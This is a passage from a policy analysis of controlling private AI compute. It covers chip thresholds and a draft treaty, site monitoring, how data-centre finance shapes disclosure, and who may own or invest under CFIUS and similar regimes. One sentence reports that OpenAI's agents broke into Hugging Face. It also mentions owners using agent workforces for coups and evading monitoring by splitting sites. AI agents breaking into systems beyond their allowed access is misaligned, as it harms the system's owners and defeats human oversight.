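Reaching the banned level would take two years. A hobbyist could therefore do some small-scale training unsupervised but would find a prohibited run impractical.

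Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone selling or moving chips would need approval, and the country would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction. The body could monitor the sites with inspectors, cameras, and power and network measurements, and could rerun declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If the body could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

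The treaty would not limit who could own the chips or how many they could own. Large data centres could stay in private hands, and small owners would move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. The treaty would also let people keep running existing models, so one person could own a million chips and a very large agent workforce, as long as the sites were open to inspection.

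It would also be less effective against a workforce spread over small sites. In the earlier illustration, 16 H100s support 160 agents, so a hundred unconnected sites of that size could support 16,000. The draft prohibits splitting up existing clusters to avoid monitoring and requires governments to make reasonable efforts to watch chip sales. It does not require every sale to be registered, because Scher and colleagues expect few unaccounted-for chips to remain outside the monitored clusters.

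Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement would be hard. They think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. It is unclear whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The threshold would also become outdated quickly. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years fewer than two H100s could do what 16 do now. They would therefore restrict AI research as well, which many scientists would find harder to accept than inspections of data centres.

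### Cost and intrusion

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon, but someone who doubts that has little reason to accept permanent inspectors in every building with more than 16 advanced chips.

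The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that governments might object too, because basic facts such as where a country's chips are and how much they can compute may reveal something about its military plans. The board suggests ways to reduce this exposure, including meters that report power use without revealing what the chips are computing, and neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together. Some experts expect that building verification into the hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

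*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the related criticism that international proposals, including those with chip registers, depend on technology that is not yet good enough for governments to rely on, such as meters inside the chip. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by starting with human inspectors, but this is more intrusive. A simple register of serial numbers needs no new technology, but its reliability depends on the people who fill it in.

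### Reports from the site

Malaysia's government has no such records. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked Washington for a list of the importers.

Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and GPU imports, and the Digital Ministry expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Operators would have to declare only GPUs under US export controls, so an owner of Chinese chips would not have to declare them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects have begun operating. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need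 to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, and that a landlord who provides only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

Electricity figures can help check declared imports. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, a site with 10,000 declared H100s should draw about 14 MW. If it drew only 5 MW, officials would have good reason to visit, because the chips might have left the country or still be in their boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that power use alone cannot establish the number of chips, because Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and either may draw less in practice. Malaysia has not said whether operators will have to give models and serial numbers.

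In the United States, the main proposals for site reporting concern the environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 9183, that would cover AI facilities, or connected groups of them, above 50 MW. Operators would report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential business information. Operators more than six months late could face a penalty, though the bill does not set an amount. Senator Ed Markey introduced a mandatory Senate version in June. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and could reintroduce the bills if they lapse with this one.

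Such reports would give the public a list of large sites and their operators, which it does not have now. They would be less useful for identifying owners, because an operator could report its electricity use, water use and emissions in full without naming the special-purpose vehicle that owns the chips or the person who controls the tenant. Congress could add a question about beneficial ownership at little extra cost, but the EPA would be an odd choice to check the answers.

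### The thresholds compared

The table converts the thresholds into H100-equivalents, assuming 15,832 TPP per H100 for rules written in TPP and 1.4 kilowatts per H100 for rules written in megawatts. For the March 2026 draft, it assumes about 54,000 TPP per GB300, which is implied by National Law Review's calculation for the B300, the processor inside the GB300. Using Epoch AI's 8-bit measure instead would lower the figures in the two GB300 rows by about a third.

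| Rule or proposal | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Counted across |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Chips in one place or networked |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | 360 | One data centre |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | 12 million TPP | 758 | Restricted customers at linked data centres |
| March 2026 draft, simplified review | 1,000 GB300s | 3,400 | One shipment |
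| H.R. 9183, environmental reports | 50 MW | 36,000 | One facility or connected group |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 790 million TPP | 49,900 | One country |
| March 2026 draft, talks between governments | 200,000 GB300s | 680,000 | One company in one country |

A firm with 5,000 H100s would be far above the treaty's limit but could own seven times as many before H.R. 9183 required a report. The figures are not directly comparable, because a limit on a whole country restricts each owner much less than the same limit on one company would. None of the rules adds up everything one person owns worldwide.

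Over time, a limit in TPP will also become stricter as chips get cheaper, while a limit in megawatts will become more lenient, because each generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the H100's 8-bit speed for about 1.4 times the rated power, so an owner who replaced H100s with B200s could hold considerably more compute and still stay below 50 MW.

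## How private compute is financed and what lenders and investors must disclose

A company that borrows to buy AI chips usually has to tell its lender who owns the company, who will rent the capacity and how long the rental contracts last. No US register records all of this. Lenders may therefore know more about a private cluster than any regulator does, and they can refuse to finance it.

Lenders and outside investors provide much of the money for private compute. In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half of that to come from outside investors, mostly as debt.

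### Six ways to pay for a cluster

The simplest way to finance private compute is with retained profits, the earnings a company keeps instead of paying to shareholders. At the end of 2025 Google, Microsoft and Amazon were still paying for their data centres in cash, according to World Journal's *透過SPV將1,200億美元支出移到表外 科技巨人籌資隱藏AI財務風險*, which relays a Financial Times analysis. This is getting harder. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) shows that free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) is falling at the five largest American data-centre companies.

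A company can also raise money by selling shares, and it never has to repay that money. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX sold $86.2 billion of stock when it went public in June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX seeks at least $32 billion in debt sale*. Shareholders own part of the company, but they rarely decide who may rent its chips.

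A loan secured on chips lets the lender seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying, but chips lose value quickly. At the 41% yearly growth in speed per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a used chip priced purely by its speed would lose about 29% of its value each year. At that rate, if a lender advances $70 million on $100 million of chips and the borrower repays $14 million a year, after two years the borrower owes $42 million and the chips are worth about $50 million, so the lender is fairly safe. If the borrower doesn't have to repay anything until the fifth year, it still owes $70 million after two years, about $20 million more than the chips are worth. The Bank of England considers the evidence on depreciation mixed, because shortages have kept older chips in demand.

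Investors can instead set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that buys the chips or the building and leases them to one tenant, whose rent repays the investors. The owner of a data centre can also sell bonds and repay them with rent from one or more tenants. Investors can trade these bonds, so the owner may not know who its creditors are.

A chipmaker can also finance a customer by investing in it, lending to it, or guaranteeing its payments. In 2025 Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment to support OpenAI data centres that would use its chips, according to Mondaq. Some of the money in such circular deals returns to the chipmaker as sales. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 circular deals and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, linked to $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, according to Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment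 correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026).

| How the owner pays | Who knows the details | What the public can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Retained profits | The company and its auditor | Total capital spending if the company is listed, otherwise very little |
| Share sale | The investors | A prospectus, regular accounts and the largest shareholders, if the company is listed |
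| Loan secured on chips | The lender | The names of the borrower and lender, and a rough description of the collateral |
| SPV with one tenant | The SPV's manager and investors | The tenant's total lease commitments, if the tenant is listed |
| Bonds backed by rents | The bond buyers and rating agencies | Perhaps a rating and some press coverage |
| Chipmaker finance | The chipmaker and its customer | Large investments and guarantees, sometimes without the customer's name |

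### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's arrangement with Blue Owl, an investment firm, combines a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) with bonds. In October 2025 they formed a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a $3 billion payment, according to Converge Digest's *Meta and Blue Owl Form $27B JV for Hyperion AI Data Center*.

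Most of the money was borrowed through a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor. World Journal puts the total at $30 billion, of which about $27 billion was debt and $3 billion was Blue Owl's equity. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025).

Meta will initially rent the whole campus for four years, with options to extend. Four years of rent would not repay that much debt, so Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it must make a capped payment based on the campus's value at that time. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $14 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe $6 billion, or less if the cap were lower.

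Meta runs the campus but owns only 20% of it, and another owner holds the remaining 80%. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted that Meta could leave the venture off its balance sheet, but called the judgement about who controls it especially challenging, according to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*. A regulator who wanted to restrict the campus's owner would also have to judge who controls it.

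The original $27 billion budget covered buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The budget apparently did not include the chips, so Blue Owl's investors may own most of the campus without owning any of its AI compute. Similarly, the Bank of England found that most AI debt had so far paid for buildings and facilities, although it expects borrowing for chips to grow considerably.

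### SpaceX's leases and CoreWeave's loans

SpaceX's latest financing pays for the chips themselves. *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV* (UA.News, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that an entity called Saturn Funding Trust sells notes to investors and passes the money to a second entity, which buys Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and leases them to SpaceX. Bloomberg's sources said SpaceX would initially lease them for about five years.

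ABC Money's *Apollo, Goldman price $44bn SpaceX financing for GPU buildout* (2026) names BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and KKR among the main investors. The equipment cost about $47.3 billion, according to documents seen by Bloomberg. If that figure still held when the sale closed, debt covers about 93% of the price. The chips alone probably wouldn't repay the investors if SpaceX stopped paying rent early in the deal, so they are relying mainly on that rent.

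The arrangement should keep the borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet, although SpaceX will have to recognise lease liabilities once the leases begin. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had earlier tried to keep debt off the balance sheet with a plan to sell equipment to an outside entity and lease it back. The deal did not meet the accounting conditions for a sale, so SpaceX eventually had to record about $13 billion of the debt as its own, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says SpaceX closed $40 billion debt deal for AI chips*.

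CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, borrows against its customers' contracts. In March 2025 it announced a special-purpose vehicle to fulfil an $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI, and in July it borrowed $2.6 billion for its OpenAI work. By December 2026 it was arranging to borrow another $4.3 billion, secured on chips and linked to a contract with Meta.

CoreWeave has said it is preparing a delayed-draw loan, in which the lender commits to a total and pays it out in stages. This gives the lender more control than a single payment would. A lender that discovers a prohibited tenant after funding half the chips may be able to withhold the money for the rest, whereas recovering installed chips could take months.

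### Public filings, private placements and ownership registers

Listed companies must publish much about their commitments. Meta disclosed about $347 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly. But a company can report hundreds of billions of dollars of leases without listing the chips at each site or the investors behind each special-purpose vehicle (SPV).

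A private placement reveals much less to the public because the issuer sells securities to selected investors and does not have to publish a prospectus. Mint reported that SpaceX's notes would be sold under Rule 144A, which allows resale to institutions that generally have at least $100 million invested in securities. The public knows a lot about SpaceX's deal because Apollo announced it, agencies rated the notes and journalists saw the documents. A family-owned company that borrowed $50 million for chips would probably not attract that attention.

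Bonds backed by data-centre rents have become less transparent. In July 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that issuers of many of these bonds did not have to make the disclosures required for similar securities or keep some of the debt themselves. The staff reasoned that a data centre, unlike a car loan, is not a financial asset that turns into cash over time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Powers's *Datacenters*.

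When an American lender makes a loan secured on chips, it normally files a notice in the borrower's home state to protect its claim against other creditors. Anyone can search these notices by the borrower's name. Each notice gives the lender's name and describes the collateral, sometimes only as "all assets", so a search can show that a company has pledged its equipment but usually not how many chips it has.

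The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to identify the owners of shell companies. It required many smaller companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. The public could not see the register, and listed companies and many larger businesses were exempt. In March 2025 the Treasury also exempted every company formed in the United States, so a Delaware shell company that borrows to buy 5,000 H100s does not have to name its owner in the register. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report their owners, except American ones.

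EU countries keep registers of who owns or controls their companies, generally with a threshold of about 25%. If five unconnected investors each own 20% of a company, none reaches the threshold, and the register may name a senior manager instead. The EU's Court of Justice ended unrestricted public access to the registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. Authorities can still use them, and EU law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering.

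Even a complete register of this kind would be of limited use for an SPV like SpaceX's, because the noteholders are creditors and SpaceX is a tenant, so neither is an owner. The register might name a trustee or a fund manager, but a regulator would most want to know who decides what the chips do. The register would need to record the main tenant as well as the owner.

### What regulators said about AI debt

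Several financial authorities tried in 2026 to add up what the largest AI companies had promised to pay. The US Federal Reserve's November report assessed AI infrastructure finance separately for the first time, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports that the European Central Bank published a total the same month. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) gives the Bank of England's total, and Business Standard's *How AI data centre spending is creating hidden debt for tech giants* describes an earlier count by the newspaper Nikkei Asia.

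| Who counted | Companies | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia | Five | Off-balance-sheet commitments | About $1.65 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Seven | Leases not yet begun, guaranteed payments and value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | The largest data-centre companies | Financial exposure, including debt and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |
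| European Central Bank | Eight, including Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | $4.5 trillion |

The totals measure different things, and all are less alarming than the same amount of ordinary debt. The Federal Reserve counts a payment due in ten years at its full value, and a company pays on a value guarantee only if the property is worth less than the guaranteed amount. The European Central Bank's total may also count some capacity twice. If Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing and Google promises to pay a landlord for the building, the total could include both promises.

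But the commitments are real, and much of the total stays off balance sheets because US accounting rules record a lease there only when the tenant can start using the property. A company can therefore owe years of rent on a data centre still under construction without showing it as debt.

The authorities' main complaint was that nobody could tell where the losses would fall. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that in November the Bank called AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that this opacity could make investors sell more heavily in a panic. The largest American banking groups have about $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) and related businesses. The Office of the Comptroller of the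 Currency, which supervises national banks, also warned banks about opaque funding and rapidly depreciating hardware (Hill, 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*).

These warnings have mostly not led to new disclosure duties. The IMF asked governments to curb borrowing where it is "excessive", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said he wanted companies to disclose accurately so that investors "know what they're getting into", and threatened action against those that did not. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) advises companies to explain any deal in which they invest in their own customers, but this is a law firm's advice, not an SEC rule.

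Better disclosure of this kind would help investors estimate their losses. It would do less for someone worried about a private owner's power, because financial regulators have little reason to look at a cluster that has no debt.

### Loan conditions as a checkpoint

Lenders can make demands that regulators do not. Before lending, they can insist on knowing who the borrower's owners and tenants are. The loan agreement can then require the borrower to report changes, let the lender inspect its records, and refuse certain tenants. If the borrower breaks these conditions, the lender can withhold money it has not yet lent or demand early repayment.

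The November 2026 remote-access rule gives lenders a financial reason to use these powers, because a tenant without a licence may have to leave. Lenders commonly measure how safely a borrower can pay with the debt service coverage ratio:

cover = yearly income after running costs ÷ yearly interest and repayments

Suppose a data centre earns $1.5 billion a year and owes $1.2 billion a year in debt payments. Its cover, which is income divided by debt payments, is 1.25. If a tenant that provides a quarter of the income cannot be licensed, income drops to $1.125 billion and cover to 0.94, leaving the data centre $75 million a year short. If it can rent half of the empty space at the old price, income recovers to about $1.31 billion and cover to 1.09.

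A borrower with cover of 1.25 can lose up to 20% of its income and still make its debt payments, rising to a third with cover of 1.5. A lender that is unsure whether a large tenant will get a licence could therefore lend less, charge more or wait for the decision.

Law firms now recommend that lenders write export-control conditions into their agreements. Katten advises data-centre owners to find out who owns their customers and whether those customers will train models, and to ban use or resale by restricted companies. It says the owners' contracts should let them audit, suspend and remove customers. It also advises lenders to treat more export-control problems as defaults, and to consider explaining the rule to investors who buy data-centre bonds. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that the conditions should still apply if customers, owners or uses change after the loan begins.

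However, a lender is likely to be much stricter before it pays out the money than afterwards. Removing the tenant in the example would push cover below 1, so the lender might prefer to overlook a breach or give the borrower more time. A law could counter this by requiring lenders to report serious breaches to a regulator, or by penalising lenders that ignore them.

American banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, but private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, have no such general duty. According to the Bank of England, the OECD estimated that private credit's share of AI investment finance rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

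Lenders already influence who can own large clusters, but they choose borrowers by judging who will repay. Elon Musk claimed in November 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but the yield on CoreWeave's bonds is partly consistent with his claim. It was 16.57% on 1 December, which implies a price of roughly 80 cents on the dollar. However, investors reportedly wanted to lend CoreWeave much more than the $4.3 billion it was seeking, probably because a contract with Meta backs that loan. Cautious lenders will usually favour the biggest companies and their suppliers, which does nothing to reduce concentration.

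### Owners who need no lender

None of these conditions applies to someone who pays from profits or savings. The 758 H100s needed to reach the November rule's threshold cost about $23.5 million at $31,000 each, and 5,000 cost $155 million. Networking and a building cost extra, but a billionaire could afford either cluster without borrowing.

Profits from agents could then pay for more chips. If the 5,000 chips earned $50 million a year after all costs, their owner could buy another 5,000 in about three years. A finance rule would delay this owner only if they wanted to grow faster than their profits allowed.

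Loan conditions also end when the borrower repays the loan. An owner could accept a lender's restrictions for five years, pay off the debt and then use the chips however the law allowed. If a government wants the restrictions to last, it has to attach them to the owner or the chips. Lenders could still help enforce them, for example by refusing to finance chips whose owner had not registered.

### Disclosure and commercial plans

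Companies can reasonably object that disclosure would reveal their plans, including when they might train their next model. A supplier that knew a contract was about to end could ask for a higher price. Anthropic's October filing, for instance, revealed when its agreements for Colossus 1 first allowed notice of cancellation, which would be useful to any company renting computing power to Anthropic.

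The objection is stronger for some facts than for others. Delivery dates, prices and site locations could help a competitor or an attacker. The name of the person who ultimately owns a cluster usually would not. Publishing it could expose that person to threats or unwanted attention, though, which was part of the EU court's concern about open registers. The SEC already lets listed companies remove some commercially harmful details from the contracts they file if they are not material to investors.

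A government could take the same approach with private owners. They would confidentially report to a regulator the owner, lender, main tenant and number of chips, and the regulator would publish only the owner's name and a broad size range. It could wait to publish until the chips were running, so that competitors would not learn about an order before delivery. Private companies would still give up some secrecy, and a leak could harm them, but lenders already have most of this information about the companies they finance.

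## Tests of who may own or invest

A lender mostly wants to know whether a cluster's owner will repay, but a government can check buyers before a purchase and refuse unsuitable ones. Under existing laws, governments test for nationality, fitness or conflicts of interest.

| Test | What officials check | Whom they could refuse | Whom they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Citizenship, headquarters, foreign shareholders | A company that a hostile government controls | A citizen secretly acting for that government, or a domestic billionaire |
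| Fitness | Criminal record, competence, source of funds | A convicted fraudster, or a buyer who can't explain where the money came from | A respectable owner who later misuses the agents |
| Conflicting interests | The buyer's other businesses and public offices | A minister whose agents would bid for government contracts | A dangerous owner with no other interests |

Nationality is the easiest of these to establish, but it is weak evidence of how an owner will behave. A fitness test gives better evidence, but only about past conduct. Nearly all the likely coup leaders that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would pass one. OpenAI would also have passed, at least until its agents broke into Hugging Face. A fitness test would be more useful against careless owners, for example if it required them to employ security staff, but there is no agreed standard of competence for running thousands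 of agents.

A strict test of conflicting interests would exclude too many companies. Google and SpaceXAI, for example, both rent computing power to Anthropic and compete with it. A regulator would probably have to accept such conflicts and impose conditions, such as keeping a customer's data away from the owner's model developers.

### Foreign buyers in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, runs the main American nationality test. It considers only whether a foreign investment threatens national security, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

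CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Proskauer's *Final CFIUS Rules Issued* describes control as the power generally to direct "important matters" of the business. CFIUS does not define control by a percentage, and Legalink's *The Expanding Scope* says that buying a stake of any size can give control.

CFIUS can also review some investments that don't give the investor control. According to the Federal Register, the business must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor must gain access to certain information, receive certain rights or take part in important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* explains that a data centre can meet the first condition by being at a landing point for undersea cables, developing critical technology such as export-controlled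 hardware or AI systems, or holding sensitive data about US citizens. CFIUS can separately review the purchase or lease of a site near certain military facilities.

Compute Law Blog's claim that AI data centres routinely meet these criteria seems too broad. A site that only runs chips it has bought does not develop them, and if its agents only trade shares for the owner, it may hold nobody else's personal data. A foreign investor could perhaps take a minority stake in such a site without a review. But data centre developers can't count on this, and WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises them to allow time for a review even when the foreign party is only a minority investor or joint-venture partner.

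Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. The main exceptions are deals involving critical technology, and deals in which a buyer at least 49% held by a foreign government acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. CFIUS has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation. It can clear the deal, impose conditions or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can make the buyer sell. CFIUS can review a completed deal that nobody reported.

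The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) rarely stops a deal. It handled 347 deals in 2025, and the president prohibited two, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025* says that CFIUS also identified thousands of possible unreported deals, investigated 90 and demanded filings for nine. These figures understate its effect, because some buyers change or abandon deals they expect CFIUS to oppose.

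Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, changed their planned share sale so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the sale. But G42 had supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and a customer that large has influence even without votes.

CFIUS also has little power over new construction. A foreign company that sets up an American subsidiary and builds a new data centre has not acquired an American business, so CFIUS can generally review the project only if the land is in a sensitive place. The Trump administration said in February 2025 that it would seek more authority over such "greenfield" investments.

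### Screening in Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in certain sensitive areas, including AI and data infrastructure, must notify the government first. If the buyer completes the deal without approval, it is void. The government can also review deals that nobody had to report, generally up to five years afterwards, and can block them, unwind them or attach conditions.

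The act covers fewer data centres than this suggests. *算力即控制权* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language article on investment screening, reports that in July 2026 Britain screened investments in data centres only where the centres served certain public bodies. The government planned to add all third-party data centres within one or two years. That would still leave out data centres that a company runs purely for its own use, which is probably how a private owner would house an agent workforce.

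Other European countries set thresholds by electrical capacity. The Netherlands reportedly requires notification when someone acquires 30% or more of the votes in a data centre of at least 50 MW, even if the investor is Dutch or from elsewhere in the EU. Germany may review investments in data centres from 3.5 MW. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, these thresholds equal about 36,000 and 2,500 H100s, so a site with 5,000 would meet the German threshold but not the Dutch one.

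The EU's original screening regulation lets governments and the European Commission comment on each other's cases but does not require any country to screen investments. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revision that would require every country to screen foreign investment in a minimum list of areas, including AI, semiconductors and critical digital infrastructure. The revision would also cover investments by EU companies that foreigners control, so foreign investors could not avoid screening by investing through those companies. National governments would still make the final decisions and would have 18 months to adapt after the regulation entered into force.

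### American money abroad

The United States also restricts what its citizens and companies may finance abroad. Since January 2025 they have had to avoid or report certain investments in AI companies with ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau. The current rule bans an investment if the company develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological, according to National Law Review. Above 10²³ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. Military and surveillance uses can also trigger the ban or the notification requirement.

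In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop these thresholds. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer make covered investments in any AI developer tied to a country of concern, and that the countries of concern would also include Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A company that builds products on somebody else's model could count as a developer, so the prohibition could cover companies that sell agents without training a large model. The Treasury took comments until 7 December and must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The current rules apply until the new ones take effect.

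The Treasury does not approve investments in advance, so investors decide for themselves whether a deal is legal (Simpson Thacher, *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act*, 2026), although the proposal would let them ask for non-binding advice. If they misjudge a deal, the penalty could be twice its value, and the Treasury could force them to sell (National Law Review, *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Unlike CFIUS, the programme also covers greenfield projects (National Law Review, *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program*, 2026).

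The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) says that the department received only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. Investors may have been avoiding Chinese AI companies or failing to report, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

The rule is meant to stop Americans from providing help as well as money. The U.S. Treasury refused investors' request for a general exemption for small stakes, because even someone who owns 4% of a young company can bring contacts, advice and prestige. It does exempt passive investments of up to $2 million in a pooled fund, and publicly traded shares that carry no special rights, so an American can still buy ordinary shares in a listed Chinese AI company.

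### China's review of Manus

Manus sells AI agents that do jobs such as screening CVs and analysing stocks. It began in China. In 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it, and some American lawmakers criticised Benchmark for backing a company with Chinese ties, according to The Straits Times' *Meta to acquire Singapore-based AI start-up Manus* (2025). Manus then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* says the move let Manus's parent company bypass American limits on investment and China's limits on sending technology and capital abroad.

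Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for a little over $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. In March the authorities summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reported that it was unclear how China would enforce this against a company in Singapore, particularly since Meta had already built the technology into some of its products.

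The companies complied anyway and separated their operations in May, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*, and the founders and three earlier investors bought back Meta's shares at the same $2 billion valuation. Regulators barred new investors from the buyback. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, took over Benchmark's stake and became the biggest outside investor. In October Manus raised over $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*.

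China probably had more leverage over the founders than over the company. A government without the power to stop the founders from travelling might have found the sale much harder to reverse. The founders have since appeared at a product launch in Singapore, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

The review was also about keeping technology out of American hands. It did little to address concerns about concentrated private power. It did not limit how many agents Manus could run or require anyone to supervise them, and it left a very large Chinese company with more influence over Manus than before.

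### Broadcasters, reactors and banks

American law has restricted who may own companies in some industries for decades. The Communications Act limits foreigners to 20% of a company that holds a broadcasting licence and to 25% of a parent company that controls one. The Federal Communications Commission can let foreigners own more of the parent, and in 2017 it let an Australian couple own all of a group of American radio stations. A fixed limit is easy to apply, and exceptions can let in harmless owners. But such a limit would be harder to enforce on AI compute, because chips don't need a frequency from the government to work, and outsiders can't hear them running as they can hear an unlicensed station.

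The Atomic Energy Act forbids licensing a nuclear reactor to a company that foreigners own, control or dominate. It sets no percentage limit, and regulators look at who can actually make decisions. Congress relaxed the ban in 2024 for owners from most OECD countries and India. American owners need a licence too, and must show that they have the skills and money to run a reactor safely. They also need consent before control of the licence passes to someone else.

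This would be a good model for a few enormous data centres, but not for small clusters. The United States has fewer than 100 commercial reactors, which take years to build and are impossible to hide. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for about 26,000 clusters at the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and each cluster could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

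Banking has the most developed fitness test. Under the Change in Bank Control Act, a person must give regulators 60 days' notice before acquiring 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares. Notice is usually required at 10% if the bank's shares trade publicly or no other shareholder would hold a larger stake. People who act together count as one buyer, so five people acting together can't avoid the test by buying 5% each. Regulators can refuse a buyer because of poor finances, incompetence or lack of integrity, and the buyer can then demand a hearing.

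Another law generally keeps companies that control banks out of ordinary commerce. Otherwise the bank might lend too freely to its owner's other businesses or refuse loans to their competitors. A similar rule for compute would stop companies from both renting out chips and developing models, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft do.

Bank regulators have learned a lot about bad owners from the many banks that have failed. They also keep inspecting a bank after approving its owner, and they can take away its deposit insurance. Regulators have no comparable record of failed agent workforces, and owners of chips don't have deposit insurance that a regulator could take away.

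### Who controls a 24% share

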